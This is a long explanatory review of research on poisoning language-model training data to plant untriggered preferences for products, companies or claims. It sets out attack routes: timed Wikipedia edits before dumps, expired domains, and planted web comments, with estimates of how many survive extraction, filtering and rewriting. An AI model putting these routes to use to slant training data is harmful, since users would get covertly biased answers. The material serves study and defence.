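# Poisoning training data to change which products, entities and claims a language model favours

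## Background: poisoned data, stated preferences and the absence of a trigger

Data poisoning is the placing of text or ratings in a language model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, someone could plant text saying that HP printers are better than Epson printers, so that a chatbot trained on it tells every user the same. Users don't have to type anything unusual to get this answer, and the chatbot's owner may not know about the planted text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained small experimental models with this bias. HP is the target entity in this example, meaning the product, company, person, country or claim that the poisoner wants the model to favour. A drug maker could try the same with a vaccine, or a government with a disputed piece of history.

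### How a language model is trained

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer feeds the model text taken mostly from the web and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than any staff could read. If enough of the text describes HP as the more reliable brand, the model becomes more likely to produce that claim, and pretraining does not check whether it is true.

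Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example questions with good answers. In preference optimisation, the developer uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings and then trains the assistant to score well on those predictions. Some developers later resume next-token training to update an existing model with newer text, which is called continual pretraining.

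Outsiders can reach some of these stages more easily than others. NIST's diagram of the process labels the raw web text as large in quantity and low in quality, and the post-training data as small in quantity and high in quality. Zhang and colleagues note that tampering with post-training data has more effect, but developers often check that data by hand, while pretraining data is too big for anyone to verify. However, text planted in pretraining data must still have an effect after the developer has applied SFT and preference optimisation. Researchers therefore measure retention, the share of a poisoning effect that remains after post-training.

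They also report a poison rate, the share of the training data that the poisoner controls. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1% of tokens, or one billion planted tokens in every trillion. A rate can also count documents or training examples, so the units matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

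### Backdoors and untriggered poisoning

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to write gibberish after a trigger and ordinary text otherwise. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough. A backdoor can have almost no effect without its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the planted behaviour appeared in at most 0.06% of samples from prompts without the trigger.

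A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, so somebody has to supply the trigger later. According to NIST's survey of attacks on predictive systems, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the finished system's input. Poisoning without a trigger doesn't require control of the input. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, which aimed to make models produce gibberish, leak private instructions, comply with harmful requests or take a fixed side in comparisons. Only the attack on comparisons used no trigger. They write that it changes the model's behaviour "globally", meaning that everyone who asks about the subject can get the slanted answer.

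The subject of a question could itself be called a kind of trigger, since a model biased towards HP shows the bias only when printers come up. The distinction is a little blurred. NIST's examples of poisoning aimed at particular queries include a model that summarises wrongly whenever a query contains a certain phrase. In practice, the cases differ in who types the words. An attacker who wants a secret backdoor picks a phrase that ordinary users will never enter, while a seller of printers wants the effect to appear in the questions that ordinary buyers ask.

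The missing trigger also makes the effect harder to measure. Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can measure its effect by running the same model with and without it. For untriggered poisoning, researchers have to train a second model on the same data without the poison, called the clean baseline, and compare the two. They need this baseline because an unpoisoned model may already favour the target. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and its unpoisoned models favoured the intended target in 51% to 57% of comparisons, depending on model size and training stage. If poisoning raised that to 60%, the shift would be 3 to 9 percentage points rather than the 10 implied by assuming a neutral model. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot normally have no clean baseline to compare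 it with.

### What a stated preference is, and three ways to measure it

A model's stated preference is which of several options it names, recommends or rates as more likely when asked. The term does not imply that the model wants anything. It comes from economics and marketing, where researchers have long compared what people say they prefer with what they choose in real settings, their revealed preferences (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025, *Alignment Revisited*). Language models can show the same gap. A model that recommends HP in conversation might still order an Epson when given a budget and a list of requirements, so a measured shift in recommendations does not establish what the model would do as a purchasing agent.

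Experiments on poisoning mostly compare the probabilities of two mirrored sentences. The tester takes a question, such as which make uses less ink, and two answers that differ only in the order of the names: "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the names swapped. The probability of a whole answer *a*, made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, given the question *q*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

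p(*a* | *q*) = p(*a*₁ | *q*) × p(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × p(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

If the pro-HP answer has the higher product, the tester counts one win for HP. The score is the percentage of wins on questions that the tester kept out of the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues held back 10 of every 50 questions, and Graf and colleagues held back 20 of every 60.

The method takes little compute, detects small differences, and works even on a model too small to hold a sensible conversation. But it counts a tiny difference in probability the same as a thousandfold one, and a model left to write its own answer might produce neither sentence or decline to choose. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first token of an answer were a very poor guide to what assistant models then wrote in multiple-choice tests, particularly on sensitive subjects where refusals were likely.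 That experiment did not cover whole sentences, so it is only a reason for caution about mirrored pairs. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which NIST notes that not all services return.

A tester can instead force a choice by asking "HP or Epson?" and accepting only those two answers, but this hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that both were equal or that it depended. The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. A forced choice would have recorded a firm preference in each of those cases, though the share of neutral answers might well be lower for printers.

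It is also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and description. One had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, but the name was acting as a tiebreaker between otherwise identical products. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed an advantage of only about 0.075 stars (by interpolation) to win half the time, though the models varied and Claude Sonnet was much the hardest to move. A poisoned model that picks its target every time in a forced choice could be just as easy to sway.

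Counting open-ended recommendations comes closest to what a shopper sees. The tester asks for a good printer without listing any options, and repeats the question many times. Repetition is necessary because answers vary greatly. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the research firm SparkToro found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time when given the same prompt again. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model and category, with web search switched off. They recorded how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. Rank helps to separate brands that appear in every list, as DeWalt and Ryobi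 both did for cordless drills, where DeWalt consistently ranked higher.

Counting the brands a model lists can miss brands it has learned about but names only in response to certain prompts. Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, both well-known American brands, never appeared when the prompt named only the product. When the prompt described a buyer and their needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. Prompts that borrowed language from the brands' own marketing raised these figures to 81% and 89%, respectively. A planted preference could likewise be absent from responses to plain requests but appear when a buyer describes a certain need.

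### Four causes of a slanted answer

None of these measures shows where a preference came from. If a chatbot keeps recommending HP, poisoned training data is one explanation among several, and usually not the most likely.

Ordinary bias in honest data can produce the same answer without any poisoning. People write more about some companies than others, and a model trained on that writing will reflect the difference. The brand effect in Chu and Hou's experiment is one example. Malthouse and colleagues found another in drills and hiking jackets, where models favoured premium brands such as Milwaukee and Patagonia and neglected mass-market ones. Across the categories they studied, brands with more Google searches tended to rank higher, although they do not claim that the searches caused the ranking.

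Manipulated web pages can also slant a chatbot's answers. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means that when a question arrives, the system searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. Someone who has altered those pages can slant the answer without changing the model's weights. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), a marketing trade built partly on this, involves publishing or adapting web content so that AI systems mention or recommend a client. It can work quickly. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it, though most of the other topics the researchers tried made little impression. A week is hardly enough time for a post to reach the tools through a web crawl, a training run and the release of a new model.

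News reports often call this "poisoning" as well. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, applied the word to the manipulation of public web content. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described how DuckDuckGo's AI search summary for a while included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, after activists had posted the story online. The article said the model had "absorbed and regurgitated" the story. Retrieval is a much simpler explanation, because a search summary can repeat a post it finds even if the model was never trained on it.

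*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), covers paid influence over chatbots, including a fictitious smart wristband that some chatbots recommended. In it, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology advised against treating all such cases alike, and said the first step is to ask whether the problem arose during training or when the model retrieved material for an answer. Deleting a page or ranking it lower can fix a retrieval problem within a day, but it does nothing for a model that has already trained on the page. A retrieval problem can also become a training problem. Lian warned of a "synthetic consensus", in which systems retrieve and quote machine-written promotion, and later models then train on the result.

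Finally, the developer may have asked for the slant. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the developer places before the user's question. In NIST's example, the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. Adding an instruction to suggest the house brand first would be enough to tilt every answer, again without changing the weights. Openly labelled advertising is a separate matter. Chu and Hou note that when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it placed them below the answers and said that it generated the answers independently.

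A tester with the right access can narrow down the source of the preference for HP. Switching off web search removes retrieval, and using the model through an API can remove the chatbot's system prompt. If the preference persists, it lies in the model. It is still hard to tell whether poisoning or unintended bias caused it. That takes the training data or a clean baseline, and usually only the developer has either.

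### Who might poison a model

Sellers have the most obvious motive because, as Zhang and colleagues note, companies gain financially if chatbots recommend their products. Most sellers have no more access than any other web user. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker in this position, who can post text on public pages but does not know which pages a developer will collect and never touches the training code, the data or the model. The buyers of GEO services in China may indicate which sellers would try to poison training data. According to the 北京青年报 article, they are often small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms, with health products and cosmetics prominent because margins are high and industry standards are immature.

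States can do the same on a larger scale. Graf and colleagues took their idea from propaganda campaigns in which one operator runs many automated accounts through ordinary public interfaces. In their version, the text is meant for web crawlers to collect. A government with its own news outlets can publish such text without relying on other people's websites. Smaller languages seem especially vulnerable, because a campaign needs less text to make up a large share of everything written in them.

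Activists also have only the public web to work with, but many of them want to sabotage the model more than promote anything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes opponents of AI who hope to make the chatbots useless. The Reddit group behind the rabies story gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews. Reddit took no action against the group on the grounds that it was clearly satire.

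Insiders have the best access. Developers get some of their fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which Souly and colleagues note an adversary could infiltrate. A contractor could favour HP in a few hundred of the example answers they write, or keep marking the pro-HP answer as better when they rate pairs of answers. An employee of the developer might be able to reach the pretraining data, the post-training data and the system prompt. It is uncertain how feasible any of this is, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied it less than the poisoning of public web pages.

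## How planted text reaches a training corpus

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a real dataset, and found two ways to do it. Both depend on the delay between someone checking a web page and someone else copying it.

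### Expired domains and Wikipedia dumps

Some large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. They bought several expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The attack does not carry over directly to text because Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open text datasets, stores the pages themselves, and a later change of domain ownership does not alter the stored copies.

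The second route, which does work on text, is to edit Wikipedia shortly before its articles are copied. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes periodic copies of its articles, called dumps. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalism stays in that dump permanently. In 2022 the order of copying was predictable, so an attacker could have timed edits accordingly. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The estimate is conservative about timing and assumes only one try per article, but it leaves out IP bans and limits on how fast an account can edit, and the researchers doubt that a real attacker would get that far. The same calculation for other languages gave 0.95% to 25.3%, and nearly two thirds of those Wikipedias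 were easier to poison than the English one.

Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user discard any picture that differs from the original. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, was introducing a new dump system in early 2026, according to a thread on its task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, so the timings from 2022 may no longer hold. Its data service for companies, Wikimedia Enterprise, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners in January 2026. The service now supplies each record with a score for the risk that editors will revert the edit. The score helps only against edits that somebody would want to revert. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia influenced language models. Those edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's rules and survived normal review.

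Wikipedia also makes up much less of the training data than it once did. Carlini and colleagues put it at over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly published training data, lists 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion, or 0.067%. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, which a document count doesn't show. The Olmo 3 developers, however, used only about two thirds of the Wikipedia text they had. An attacker who altered 6.5% of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents in the pool would still have changed about 430,000 of them. But about 97% of the documents in the pool are ordinary web pages from Common Crawl.

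### From a comment to the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for text planted on those ordinary pages. Their attacker posts comments under other people's articles, for example praising HP under a printer review. The probability that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training corpus is the product of three terms:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

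The vertical bar means "given that". P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages on which an outsider can post. P(captured) is the probability that the comment remains after software converts the saved page to plain text, and P(not filtered) is the probability that the page then passes every filter.

Planted text can enter a training corpus only if a crawler visits the page and stores it, and crawlers miss many pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed eight websites that Reddit users had identified as feeding generated text to crawlers, some of it nonsense and some fluent but wrong. Common Crawl had stored such text from only three of them. One of the others blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, where Common Crawl's software could not read it. Still, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from the three sites in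 the first half of 2026. It also holds pages from the pro-Russian Pravda network.

To exclude sites that crawlers miss, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had collected in late 2025, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments, rather than posting on live sites, and replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They ran these pages through the pipeline behind Olmo 3. Text extraction, which removes menus and other text outside the main content, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

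The filters removed far more. Rule-based filters drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A language filter then keeps only pages that are probably in English. Finally, a classifier, which is a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores each page for quality, and pages below the threshold for their topic drop out. Only 5.5% of the pages that still had their planted comment passed all three. Multiplying the terms gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of crawled pages. At that rate, getting 250 pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts:

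| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

These filters work on whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. *Olmo 3* reports that deduplication, which removes copies, cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. But document-level deduplication made no difference to the planted comments, presumably because a comment is only a small part of its page.

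None of the filters checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran deliberately faulty code through a published pipeline for filtering code, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three of the researchers inspected a sample by hand and found real errors in two thirds of the faulty documents, a share the pipeline had barely reduced. They also tested poisoned examples from three published attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. A false claim about printers also has nothing in its form that would show it is false.

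### What the 0.13% means

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the first is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents in the filtered pool. Correcting this mismatch strengthens their argument, because most crawled pages fail the filters and the planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. Both figures are upper limits, since an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment system to reach the first and rewrite all of Wikipedia to reach the second.

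Most of the 190,000 attempts would be on pages with no comment system, where they would fail, so the attacker would need only about 6,500 successful posts. But in a larger scan, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that people could use without an account. If only those pages count, the inclusion rate falls to about 0.03%, and 250 pages would take about 820,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters, which the simulation did not include, would raise the number further.

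The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues on backdoors, and a preference that works without a trigger may need more. The lowest poison rate at which Graf and colleagues tested for a shifted preference was 0.001% of training tokens. In the Olmo 3 training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, that would be 59 million tokens, or roughly 1.2 million surviving comments of the length they used. Comments look like a slow way to poison a large model if the effect depends on the share of tokens, but far fewer would be enough if it depends on the number of documents, as it did for backdoors.

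### Why advertisements drop out

Sellers can't reliably plant text in a training corpus by buying automated advertisements, because crawlers almost never save the advertisements' words. The site owner leaves an empty slot in the page, and when a reader opens the page, code runs an auction and loads the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

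Some crawlers do run the code, so they revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers hide the contents of such frames from the surrounding page for security reasons. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code rather than advertisers' writing. Extraction software may discard such text anyway. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another open pipeline, lists "advertisement noise" among what it removes at that stage.

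This applies only to automated advertising. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which the site owner chooses and adds to the page. A crawler treats a paid article that praises HP as ordinary text, and the article would face the same filters as any other.

### Rewriting by another model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used. They planted each kind in more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

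Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3% of the pages. The random characters meant to teach a model gibberish survived on 1.2%, and the word-for-word repetition meant to make it leak its instructions survived on 1.0%. In the fourth kind of planted text, aimed at harmful requests, the harmful content survived on 70.0% of pages but the trigger on only 6.7%.

The difference arises because paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording. A faithful paraphrase should preserve the claim that "HP printers are more reliable than Epson printers", and may even improve its English. A trigger or a string of random characters disappears because it depends entirely on exact wording. Rewriting therefore offers much less protection against untriggered poisoning than against backdoors. Combined with the earlier stages, it would lower the inclusion rate for a preference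 claim from 0.13% to about 0.09%. That figure is based on one model and one instruction, and a developer who asked for opinions to be left out might get a very different result.

### Other pipelines

All of these survival rates come from the Olmo 3 pipeline, and other pipelines differ a lot. Extraction software alone has a large effect. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three extraction programs, followed by identical filters. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one program. Resiliparse, the program that Graf and colleagues used, is unusually permissive. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for such software, puts its rate of letting through unwanted page elements at 22.8%, against 6.6% for Trafilatura, a common alternative. A stricter program might drop more comments, but this is uncertain because Li and colleagues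 list comments among the content that Trafilatura is designed to keep.

Filters vary even more. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the same deliberately faulty English text through three published pipelines, and 0.1% of it passed the first, 13.0% the second and 50.8% the third. The 5.5% for planted comments could therefore be much too high or much too low for another developer. Even filters that remove most planted text can let some through. The same researchers searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training dataset, and found one page of generated nonsense from one of the three sites in Common Crawl.

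Developers also reuse each other's filtered data. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on three datasets derived from Common Crawl, including the Olmo 3 web data, with the original developers' quality filters left in place. A planted page that gets through one open pipeline can therefore reach several models. Other developers collect pages from more sources and apply their own filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers, with different filters for code, mathematics, science and general English. Nobody has published an estimate for this kind of collection comparable to the one for comments.

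The largest laboratories disclose less. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a research group in Ireland, reviewed the summaries available in August 2026 and reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these summaries which comment sections the laboratories collect or how much of that text reaches a model.

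## How a model comes to favour one thing over another

Next-token training makes each text in the corpus, planted or not, slightly more probable. A preference builds up when most of the text comparing two things favours the same one.

### One-sided text and the log-odds

The log-odds measure how far a model leans towards one side. For a question *q*, such as which make of printer is better, they compare the answer "HP is better than Epson" with its mirror image:

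*L* = log p("HP is better than Epson" | *q*) − log p("Epson is better than HP" | *q*)

*L* is zero when the two answers are equally probable and positive when the HP answer is more probable. A value of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) means the HP answer is twice as probable as the other. The mirrored-sentence test that Zhang and colleagues used checks only whether *L* is above zero.

The two answers first differ at the brand name, so it is easiest to follow what training does to that one token. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between the HP and Epson scores equals log p(HP) − log p(Epson). Suppose that a training text continues with "HP", and that the training step adjusts the scores directly, with step size η. The step raises the HP score by η(1 − p(HP)) and lowers the Epson score by η × p(Epson), so the log-odds rise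 by

Δ*L* = η × (1 − p(HP) + p(Epson))

This is positive unless the model is already certain of HP, so every text favouring HP strengthens the preference, but by less as the preference grows. If each name has a probability of 50%, the log-odds rise by η. If HP is at 90% and Epson at 10%, they rise by only 0.2η, while a text favouring Epson would lower them by 1.8η. One Epson text then cancels out nine HP texts, so training settles at 90% if nine texts in ten favour HP. In this simplified case, the model's probabilities end up matching the proportions in the text.

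Real training changes weights that the model uses for many questions, so a text about ink can also affect an answer about reliability. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured the effect of single texts in real models. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented people and events. In some runs, they inserted the passages ten times, 100 training steps apart. The log-probability of the invented facts jumped after each insertion, then partly fell back as the model trained on other text. The remaining gains added up over the repetitions.

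Exact copies of a passage raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, so the log-probability ended at a similar level in both cases. With paraphrases, the model learned reworded versions of a fact almost as well as the original sentence. Nothing else in the corpus competed with the invented facts, so the experiment shows how one side of the log-odds rises but gives little evidence about what happens when two claims compete.

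### A counting model

A simple counting model can illustrate such a contest. Assume that the probability of favouring A equals the share of comparisons in the training text that favour A. If the corpus has *N* comparisons of A and B, a share *p* of them favours A, and someone adds *m* planted comparisons that all favour A, the new share is

(*pN* + *m*) / (*N* + *m*)

If a corpus contains 20,000 comparisons of two famous brands, evenly split, adding 5,000 that favour one brand raises its share to (10,000 + 5,000) / 25,000, or 60%. For two obscure brands with only 200 comparisons, 50 planted ones have the same effect, since (100 + 50) / 250 is also 60%. In a pool of 10 billion documents, about the size of the one used for Olmo 3, with one comparison per document, the planted text would make up 0.00005% of documents in the first case and 0.0000005% in the second, a hundredfold difference. In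 this model, the planted text's share of the comparisons between the two brands therefore matters much more than its share of the whole corpus.

| Share favouring A, starting from 50% | Planted comparisons needed, 20,000 existing | Planted comparisons needed, 200 existing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 70% | 13,333 | 133 |
| 80% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 90% | 80,000 | 800 |

A little poisoned text is therefore enough to make a language model lean slightly towards something, but making it favour that thing almost every time takes much more. The same reasoning suggests that subjects with little reliable text, known as data voids, are the most exposed.

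These shares differ from the scores that poisoning experiments report. If HP's share were 60% on every question about printers, a model writing its own answers would favour HP about 60% of the time, but the mirrored-sentence test would record HP as the winner every time because the log-odds would always be slightly positive.

### How well counting predicts what models learn

The counting model assumes that training gives true and false statements equal weight. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that matched these frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models put 43.5% to 48.8% on the correct one, depending on the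 size of the model. The range was 46.7% to 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison put 59.0% on the correct solution.

Truth thus had an advantage only when the falsehoods disagreed with each other, and only in the largest model. Repeating one poisoned claim is more like training on the consistent false rule, which the models did not filter out. The result may not carry over fully to brands, because the models had at most 86 million weights and one consistent false rule of a different design did lose slightly to the truth. Krestnikov could not explain why.

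Findings from real training data are consistent with the idea that the balance of text affects the positions a model takes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, using documents sampled from the training data of three families of open models. For each issue, the balance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of both, so it does not depend on how much of the corpus concerns the issue. This measure correlated closely with the models' positions, at 0.88 on average and 0.91 to 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model, which had not yet had any post-training.

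The researchers report an association and do not claim that the data caused the positions. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's positions would probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own training data.

Counting works less well for very rare and very common text. A model may not learn a very rare comparison at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the training data, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it had learned almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a small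 model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever most improves the model's predictions. Facts that seldom appear improve them too little to be stored.

At 30%, each biography accounted for roughly one token in a million. The 250 comparisons of obscure brands in the example above would be far rarer, at one document in 40 million. A small model might ignore all of them, whether planted or genuine. The threshold falls as models grow, so large models may be easier to poison on obscure subjects. However, Gu and colleagues tested facts and reasoning tasks rather than preferences.

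When poisoned text is common, the counting model predicts too large an effect. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues poisoned, raising the poison rate a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens, increased the score on mirrored pairs only from 63.7% to 71.5%. The counting model predicts some levelling off, but the score should still have come close to 100%, because the higher rate meant about 52 million tokens of one-sided text, which must have vastly outnumbered the honest comparisons. The test questions were new to the model, and the preference evidently carried over to only some of them.

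### Naming a brand and recommending one

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether models recommend the same brand that they name, as they would if they simply repeated the most common one. The test covered 102 models and 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers. Parikh asked each model to name a brand, to choose one and to recommend one, each eight times per category. In separate conversations, he asked for a recommendation and then "Which one would you pick?", four times per category.

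| What the model was asked to do | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' most common brand differs from the one they name |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

The models usually named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but picked Brooks when asked to choose one. They also named Chrome but picked Firefox, named Google but picked DuckDuckGo, and named Delta but picked Singapore Airlines. The brands they named were market leaders. Most of the brands they picked were smaller, with a specialist or enthusiast following, and a few were premium brands such as Hermès.

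The models still included the market leader, the brand they usually named, in 83% of their recommendation lists, and put it first in 60% of those. They then picked it from only 37% of the lists that included it, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

The models also agreed with each other. On each of the three questions that asked for a judgement, the most common brand made up between 60% and 69% of the answers. The switch away from the named brand appeared in models from every laboratory with at least three models in the study. However, how much models favoured their own company's products varied by laboratory. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other companies' models did.

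The questions were short and included no information about the buyer, so the picks may not match a model's picks in a longer conversation. In 17% of the two-part conversations, the model made no pick. Web search might also change the picks, but in a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 did not use the available search tool in any of the 42 categories. It still moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did.

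### When the recommendation forms

To find out when in training the difference arises, Parikh used three open models whose developer has published a version from each stage: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

Part of the difference already exists after pretraining. A base model does not reliably answer questions, but it can complete a sentence. Given "A well-known web browser is", Tulu's base model continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20. This is compatible with counting if the relevant texts are the ones that give advice. Chrome could be the most common browser in text about browsers in general, while Firefox is more common in text that recommends one. Parikh did not count brands in the pretraining data, so this is a guess.

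He then gave the models from every stage the same kind of list, with the named brand, the picked brand and a third one, and measured the probability of each as the answer to "Which one would you pick?" SFT left the picked brand's share, relative to the named brand, close to where it had been in the base model. DPO, the training on pairs of answers, raised it in all three models:

| Model | Change from SFT to DPO, in percentage points | 90% interval |
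|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +16 | 7 to 25 |

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, left the share about where DPO had put it.

Other tests link the change less clearly to DPO. When Olmo 3 7B picked from its own lists in freely generated answers, its picks changed during reinforcement learning, even though the probabilities had already shifted at DPO. In Olmo 3.1 32B, direct recommendations had already shifted a good deal at SFT. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so commercial models may have reached similar picks in a different way.

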